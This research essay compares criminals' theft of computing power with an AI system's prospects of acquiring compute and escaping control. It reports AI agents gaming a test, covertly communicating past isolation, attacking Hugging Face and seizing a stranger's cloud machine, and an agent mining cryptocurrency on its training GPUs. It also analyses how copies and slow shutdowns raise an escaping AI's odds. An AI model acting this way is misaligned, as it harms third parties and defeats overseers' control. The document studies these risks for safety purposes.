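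Larger models need better hardware, but not necessarily the newest. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by Ornn, a company that tracks chip prices, argues that long-running AI agents and large batches of tests can tolerate delays and run on whatever hardware is cheapest. It found that the A100 ran one mid-sized open-weight model more cheaply than its successor, the H100, although the two chips were measured in different setups. A thief who takes over an older AI server may therefore still get a good deal of useful work from it. Both chips are built for data centres, so this finding doesn't apply to cameras or routers.

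Splitting one large model between machines is harder, even inside a data centre. GMI Cloud's *How much does it cost to rent NVIDIA H100 GPUs* warns of severe bottlenecks when more than two to four H100s share demanding work over the slower of two common types of connection. GMI Cloud charges more for the faster type, so it has a reason to stress the difference. But even the slower type is thousands of times faster than a home internet connection.

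People have nonetheless run large models over the internet. In 2022, Borzunov and colleagues presented Petals, which splits a model between volunteers' computers. It ran BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, at about one token per second. The volunteers' graphics cards had far more memory than a television box has, so relatively few machines had to pass results to each other.

Training a model, which means adjusting its parameters until it performs well, usually requires much more communication between machines than running it. In the standard method, each machine calculates adjustments from its own examples, and the machines combine these before the next step. For a model with ten billion parameters, the adjustments come to about 20 GB per step. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second would need more than two hours to send them, so the uploads alone would take 25 years over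 100,000 steps.

Newer training methods require much less communication between machines. With DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, machines train separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. On fairly small models, it performed as well as standard training with 500 times less communication. The same saving would cut 25 years of uploads to about 18 days.

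DiLoCo still requires a lot of memory, however. Training typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 160 GB for a model with ten billion parameters, and in DiLoCo's basic form each participant needs that much. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train a model of that size across three continents, but each of the up to 14 participants was a server with eight H100s. Methods have probably improved since then, but these results suggest that a thief could train a model across a dozen good servers in different countries but not across a million cameras.

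### Mining: a few weeks of work per address

Researchers can rarely connect what an operator earned to the number of machines that did the work. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil could do so for two wallets from Freebuf, the largest Monero campaign in their study, because the pool that banned the wallets counted the internet addresses using them.

Machines at 5,352 addresses had earned 362.6 XMR for one wallet, or about 0.07 XMR per address. Machines at 8,099 addresses had earned 1,283.7 XMR for the other, or about 0.16 XMR per address. At the whole campaign's average of about $122 per XMR, each address brought in about $8 for the first wallet and $19 for the second.

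To convert these sums into computing time, we can assume that a home PC supplied one millionth of Monero's total mining power, which is roughly right for a decent desktop in 2018. Coinhive's earnings and its share of that power imply that all miners together earned about 3,850 XMR a day that year. The PC would therefore have needed about 18 days of non-stop mining to earn 0.07 XMR, and 41 days to earn 0.16. Slower machines, or miners that ran only when the owner was away, would have taken longer.

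As with Mirai, one computer can appear under several addresses, and hundreds of office PCs can share a single address, so the earnings per computer could be higher or lower than these figures.

Other campaigns did worse. The Zephyr campaign that Dahan studied had earned at most about $1.80 per active victim.

### A million servers, but about 6,000 at a time

The Mykolaiv suspect allegedly earned about $2 from each of his million virtual servers. How long a server has to run to earn $2 depends on its size and on how much mining returns for each dollar of computing.

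At Parks's return of 28 cents per dollar, each server would have used about $7 worth of computing. The cloud provider Nebius introduced rates in October 2026 of $0.015 an hour for each virtual processor and $0.0045 an hour for each gigabyte of memory, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. At those rates, a small server with two virtual processors and 8 GB of memory costs 6.6 cents an hour, so $7 would pay for about four and a half days. It would pay for less than seven hours on a server 16 times as large.

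Spread over two years, the total of about $7.1 million would pay for roughly 6,200 of the small servers running at any one time. That is still a large operation, but 6,200 is less than 1% of the number police gave.

The estimate is rough, partly because the server prices come from a different provider several years later. If mining returned only 14 cents per dollar, he would have had about 12,400 small servers at a time, which is still far below a million.

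### METR's stolen credits

The thief who stole METR's key used about $600,000 of AI credits in three weeks, or about $1,190 an hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that an H100 cost $2.35 an hour on a one-year contract in March 2026, the month of the theft. At that price, $600,000 would have rented about 510 H100s for three weeks.

Anyone renting for only three weeks would have paid more than the contract price. IntuitionLabs gives Google's list price for a server with eight H100s as $88.49 an hour, or about $11 per chip. The money would have covered only about 110 chips at that price. Rents also change quickly. The October transaction price in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) would reduce the number of chips from 510 to about 430.

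Renting that many chips at short notice might have been impossible in any case. SemiAnalysis, which helps AI companies find chips to rent, found that short-term capacity was sold out in early 2026. When it looked for just 64 H100s or similar chips, half the providers it asked had none left. The shortage affects thieves too, because a stolen cloud account can't start chips that the provider doesn't have available.

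The thief got the use of fewer than 510 chips, because an AI company's prices cover more than the chips that produce an answer. They also have to help pay for staff, developing new models and chips that stand idle when demand is low, and they may include a profit. Ornn's calculations give an idea of the cost of idle chips. Running a mid-sized open-weight model on rented H100s costs about $0.27 per million output tokens if the chips are always busy, but $0.64 under more realistic conditions.

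SemiAnalysis was paying an average of about $5 per million tokens for its own AI use. At that price, METR's credits would have bought about 120 billion tokens. Producing that many with Ornn's mid-sized model would cost about $77,000 at the realistic rate. This comparison exaggerates the markup, because the thief probably used larger, more capable models, and the $5 average may include the text that users send, which is cheaper to process.

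It is fairer to compare models that perform about equally well. Ornn found that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. A fifth of $600,000 would have rented about 100 H100s at the contract price. That is probably a better estimate of how much computation the thief got, although a closed model may cost more partly because it uses more computation.

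### Compared with AI companies

The table converts the best-documented thefts into H100s at $2.35 an hour and shows how long OpenAI would have needed to do the same amount of computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1,743,000 H100s in December 2025, with a likely range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The lower figures for the thefts of AI access use the one-fifth adjustment.

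| Theft | Value of the computing | Duration | Equivalent in H100s | Time OpenAI would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mykolaiv suspect | About $7.1 million | 2 years | 170 | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Parks | $3.5 million | 8 months | 260 | 51 minutes |
| METR's thief | $600,000 | 3 weeks | 100 to 510 | 2 to 9 minutes |
| One of the worst days in Google and Mandiant's study | $100,000 | 1 day | 350 to 1,800 | 18 to 88 seconds |

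These figures are probably too high, especially for Parks, whose providers would have charged him more than a contract customer pays. At Google's list price, the estimate for him would fall from 260 chips to about 54.

AI companies have also grown since December 2025. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spends $600,000 about every eight minutes. None of the known thieves came close to the computing power of a leading AI company. An operator would need thousands of thefts as large as METR's, running at once, to come close.

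Running a model takes far less computing power than competing with the companies that develop the best ones. One server with eight H100s can hold a model as large as Kimi K2.5. At $2.35 per chip per hour, the server costs $18.80 an hour, or about $165,000 a year. The 100 chips in the METR estimate would fill 12 such servers, and each server could process many requests at once.

Some thefts took computing worth as much as the computing needed to train a capable model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. It valued this at $5.6 million, less than the $7.1 million of computing that the Mykolaiv suspect may have used. But his computing was spread over 1,500 accounts and a million short-lived servers. He could mine cryptocurrency on those, but he couldn't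 have trained V3 without a fast cluster like DeepSeek's, which had 2,048 chips.

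## Does the criminal record tell us what an AI system could do?

Criminals have obtained far less computing power than an AI company uses, but in a few cases it was enough to run several copies of a capable model. Their history suggests an argument about AI with three premises:

- People with modest skill have obtained other people's computing power.
- Failures rarely stopped them for good.
- An AI system would have at least as much skill as they had.

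If all of these are true, an AI system that tried to get computing power would seem likely to succeed eventually. But this also depends on the system's position being much like a criminal's, and it is very different in one respect. A criminal who loses every infected machine can start again from a laptop, but an AI system is a program running on somebody's computers and can't try again if it loses all of them.

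### The kind of computing power criminals obtained

People with modest skill have stolen computing power. The 8220 Gang built its botnet with other people's scripts, and the operator who attacked Dyn apparently added nothing to Mirai's code. But the criminal record mostly leaves out beginners who failed, so although it is good evidence that some people with modest skill succeed, it is poor evidence that most would.

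A bigger problem is that most of these people obtained the wrong kind of computing power for running a copy of an AI system. Cameras and television boxes can't run a large AI model at a useful speed. An AI system with a stolen key to a hosted model could use that model's answers to help it steal something else, but the key wouldn't let it run a copy of itself.

To run independently, a large model needs servers with AI chips. Few of the known thieves got those, and one of the suspected cases involved UNC6508, an espionage group with years of experience. So there is plenty of evidence that modest skill is enough to steal computing power in general, but little about whether it is enough to steal the kind a large model would need. Small models can run on an ordinary PC, but they would be worse at carrying out thefts.

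### Technical skill and practical knowledge

AI systems now have more technical skill than many of the criminals described so far. The 8220 Gang relied on flaws that other people had found. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, using a method that one of the agents had worked out.

RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, found gaps in AI models' practical knowledge. It divided self-copying into parts and tested models on each one. The best models could start machines at a cloud provider, but they had trouble passing the identity checks that providers require and setting up copies that would keep running. Models have improved a great deal since then, but these weaknesses were in the same kind of work that botnet operators found hardest to buy.

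METR, the nonprofit that lost $600,000 of AI credits to a thief, has studied this question for several years. In November 2024 it published a threat model of "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire computing power, keep it and avoid being shut down, without human help. METR judged that sufficiently capable agents would face no decisive barrier to doing this on a large scale, but the agents of the time were not that capable.

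A year later, METR concluded that agents built within the next six months were unlikely to manage rogue replication if progress stayed on trend. Police and fraud teams would be working against them, so they would have to carry out complicated operations much more reliably than agents at the time could. Those agents also did worse in everyday situations than in tests. Some could solve programming problems that take a person an hour, yet made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

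That conclusion depended on a forecast. METR scores an agent by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored about 2 hours 40 minutes, and METR's worst-case projection for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR considered even a score of 20 hours too low for rogue replication. But by June 2026, METR (2026) reported that agents could complete some tasks that would take people weeks. Those tasks may not be comparable with the earlier ones, but the six months had already ended by then.

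METR has also looked at a nearer source of computing power, the company that built the AI system. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and examines whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

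Computer crime is a poor guide to what an AI agent inside an AI company could do, because nearly all the thieves were outsiders. Such an agent already has access to some of the company's chips, so it doesn't have to open an account, pass an identity check or pay anyone. But the company can inspect its own machines, whereas no botnet victim could inspect the operator's laptop.

Reliability also matters more for an AI system than for a criminal. If a stolen set of servers has a 99% chance of surviving each day, its chance of surviving 100 days is about 37%. A miner can tolerate those odds because losing the servers only interrupts the income. An AI system running on the servers would be gone unless it had another copy elsewhere.

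### Could sellers refuse to supply an AI system?

An AI system with money might not have to steal computing power, because it could rent or buy chips. Some participants in online debates about AI systems that copy themselves have argued that it might be hard to stop an AI system from making money through crime, but that it would be fairly easy to stop it from spending the money on chips.

Others thought that small purchases would be almost impossible to prevent. AI chips are scattered around the world, nobody keeps track of most of them, and many sellers ask few questions. Some countries could keep their rules lax even if others tightened theirs. One participant had just rented three servers with eight H100s each without an identity check. Those servers would cost about $56 an hour at the contract price used earlier.

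The participants also disagreed about what would happen as such a system grew. One argued that the more work it did, the easier it would be to detect and shut down. Another replied that it could split into dozens or hundreds of separate groups, so finding one would not expose the rest. But this participant did not claim that AI systems could get hold of 5% of the world's chips, and thought the world could keep them out of most of the supply.

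Parks's fraud fits the view that small purchases are hard to prevent, since he quickly replaced the accounts that a provider suspended. But he was a real person, and his providers had no reason to suspect him of anything worse than not paying. They would probably have tried harder to keep out an AI system that was copying itself. A very large order would also be harder to hide, and might be impossible to fill during a shortage like the one in early 2026.

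### ROME's unauthorized mining

At least one AI agent has itself carried out cryptojacking. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an agent designed for programming and similar work. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the servers training ROME, an AI agent. The developers first suspected a break-in or a faulty setting. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals, and the developers found from their own records that they coincided with times when the agent was running code. Among other things, the agent had used GPUs meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency.

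None of the agent's tasks included or required this. The developers call the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training, but don't identify a goal the mining served or report how much the agent mined. METR counts it as overreach when an agent acquires or uses resources it wasn't meant to have, or breaks out of a test environment.

The mining is good evidence that an agent can start misusing computing power without anyone intending it to. It is weaker evidence that an agent could get computing power from strangers, because ROME only had to redirect GPUs that its developers had already supplied.

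### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents went much further in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 records of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files agents sent each other.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to break into a program using one particular flaw, but the test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40% of the programs. Many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

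The agents also took over a cloud machine that somebody else had rented. They used it for internet research and later to prepare the attack. So they did obtain other people's computing power, but as a means to other ends. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. A short summary with the same title, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), lists shared infrastructure and credentials among their other reasons.

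Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the answer to any of their tasks, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they got it. They could have scored full marks by handing in the answers. Instead, hundreds of them spent days on elaborate ways to fool a check that OpenAI had never set up. Like the operator who attacked Dyn, they did a lot of damage without understanding what they were dealing with.

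80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* offers a simple explanation for this kind of behaviour. Developers reward models for solving hard problems by whatever means they can find, or more exactly for convincing the developers that they have solved them. If so, a difficult task may be enough to make an agent go after computing power, even if it doesn't want computing power for its own sake.

The attack isn't a good guide to what a single AI agent could do outside a laboratory. OpenAI supplied all the agents' computing power, and some agents could keep working for days. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but OpenAI had switched off safeguards that would probably have blocked many of their actions.

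The investigation itself is also open to some doubt. The investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and far too much material to read, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They noticed no lies but could not rule out that the model had misled them.

### Are breakouts still science fiction?

Before the attack, Hughes and colleagues wrote that scenarios in which AI systems break out and take control of money, computers and physical systems "seem to be science fiction". They acknowledged that a few unreleased models had escaped from test environments, but said that publicly available models had not shown this ability.

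The July attack makes part of that judgment outdated. The agents reached the internet and ran their own programs on another company's servers, and some used a publicly available model. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside a test environment.

Hughes and colleagues could still be right about the more extreme scenarios, since getting into a company's servers for a few days is a long way from taking lasting control of a country's infrastructure. But their main evidence, discussions on crime forums, doesn't settle the question. It is evidence of how criminals use AI, and an AI system acting on its own would have no need to discuss its plans on a forum.

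### How the cost of failure affects the argument

A slightly simpler version of the earlier formula for criminals can show which premise matters most. Here *q* is the share of all attempts, instead of the share of failures, that end the effort for good. The AI system's chance of eventual success is then

*S* = *p* / (*p* + *q*).

The table uses invented numbers and assumes that one attempt in a thousand succeeds, so *p* is 0.001.

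| Chance that an attempt ends the effort (*q*) | Chance of eventual success | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 99% | 990 |
| 0.0001 | 91% | 909 |
| 0.001 | 50% | 500 |
| 0.01 | 9% | 91 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10 |

The AI system is equally skilled in every row, but its chance of eventual success ranges from near certainty to almost zero. More skill would help, but the system would need a lot of it. If *q* were 0.01, it would have to succeed in 99% of its attempts to get back to a 99% chance of eventual success. The argument from computer crime therefore depends more on whether AI systems could keep trying after they fail, as criminals can, than on whether they are as skilled as criminals.

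Running many copies of an AI system at once doesn't necessarily improve the odds of success. If one copy's fatal failure ends the effort for all of them, 100 copies make attempts 100 times faster, but the fatal failure also tends to come 100 times sooner, so the chance of succeeding before then stays the same. One criminal's failure doesn't stop the others. If 100 criminals worked separately and each had a 9% chance of eventual success, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

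Copies help much more if the response is slow. Suppose *q* is 0.01, each copy makes ten attempts a day, and the system's developer needs three days after a fatal failure to shut everything down. One copy can make another 30 attempts in that time, which raises its chance of success from 9% to about 12%. A hundred copies can make another 3,000, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds to about 95%. Those late successes count only if the developer can't shut down the new computing power too.

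This calculation treats the attempts as independent, but copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. Many of OpenAI's agents, for example, made the same mistake about how the test was scored. If every copy follows a plan that can't work, making 3,000 attempts instead of one doesn't raise the chance of success.

### Would discovery stop an AI system for good?

Once OpenAI understood what its agents had done, it stopped them far more thoroughly than police usually stop criminals. It received an alert on 19 July 2026 and found evidence the next day that its agents might have been behind the attack. It stopped the test, and by 23 July it had shut down all work using that family of research models and locked away the weights, the files that contain a model's parameters. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. The company described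 the model as "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted", according to Fortune (2026).

A developer can shut down every copy of a model on its own computers. Police have no equivalent power, since arresting one person who used Mirai's code did nothing to the others who had it. But a developer can miss a copy, as OpenAI did with another version from the same model family, which it found and shut down on 29 July.

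Before that, the agents had recovered quickly from a disruption because, as with Kimwolf's operators, a method similar to their earlier one still worked. OpenAI began a security investigation on 5 July, after agents' activity caused an outage. The next day it replaced the system they had been using to communicate, which erased their messages. It restarted its experiments on 7 July, and within a day new agents had again found a way to leave each other messages, without needing to remember the earlier attempt.

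The response was also slow. Fortune (2026) traces the attack's origins to 7 May, about 11 weeks before OpenAI shut the models down. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't connect the agents to the attack for another week. In the model above, large numbers of copies are useful because of delays like these.

It also matters whether *q* refers to one agent or to the whole effort. One agent's run could end without much effect on the others. One agent passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. Others agreed to experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing the test, because the results might help the group. Few criminals would go to prison so that strangers could learn from their mistakes. An AI system can't go to prison, so the threat of arrest may do little to deter it.

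ROME's developers responded more mildly to its mining, collecting examples of safe behaviour for further training. That training could stop the model from trying again, whereas a takedown leaves a botnet operator free to do so. But the model will have another opportunity to mine if the training fails. OpenAI may have reacted more strongly because its agents had attacked another company, but two cases are too few to estimate how often discovery would end an AI system's efforts.

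In both cases the developer controlled the computers the model was running on. If an open-weight model were running on stolen servers, its developer couldn't switch it off. Companies and police would have to find the servers one by one, as they do with botnets, and there would be nobody to arrest unless a person had started the model. They might try harder than they do with an ordinary cryptominer, because a self-copying AI system would seem much more dangerous. But neither ROME nor the attack on Hugging Face shows how well such a search would go.

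*q* could therefore fall sharply when a copy first starts running somewhere its developer can't reach. Until then, the developer can stop every attempt and may have a record of it. Botnet operators usually see the opposite pattern, attracting little attention at first and much more once the botnet is large.
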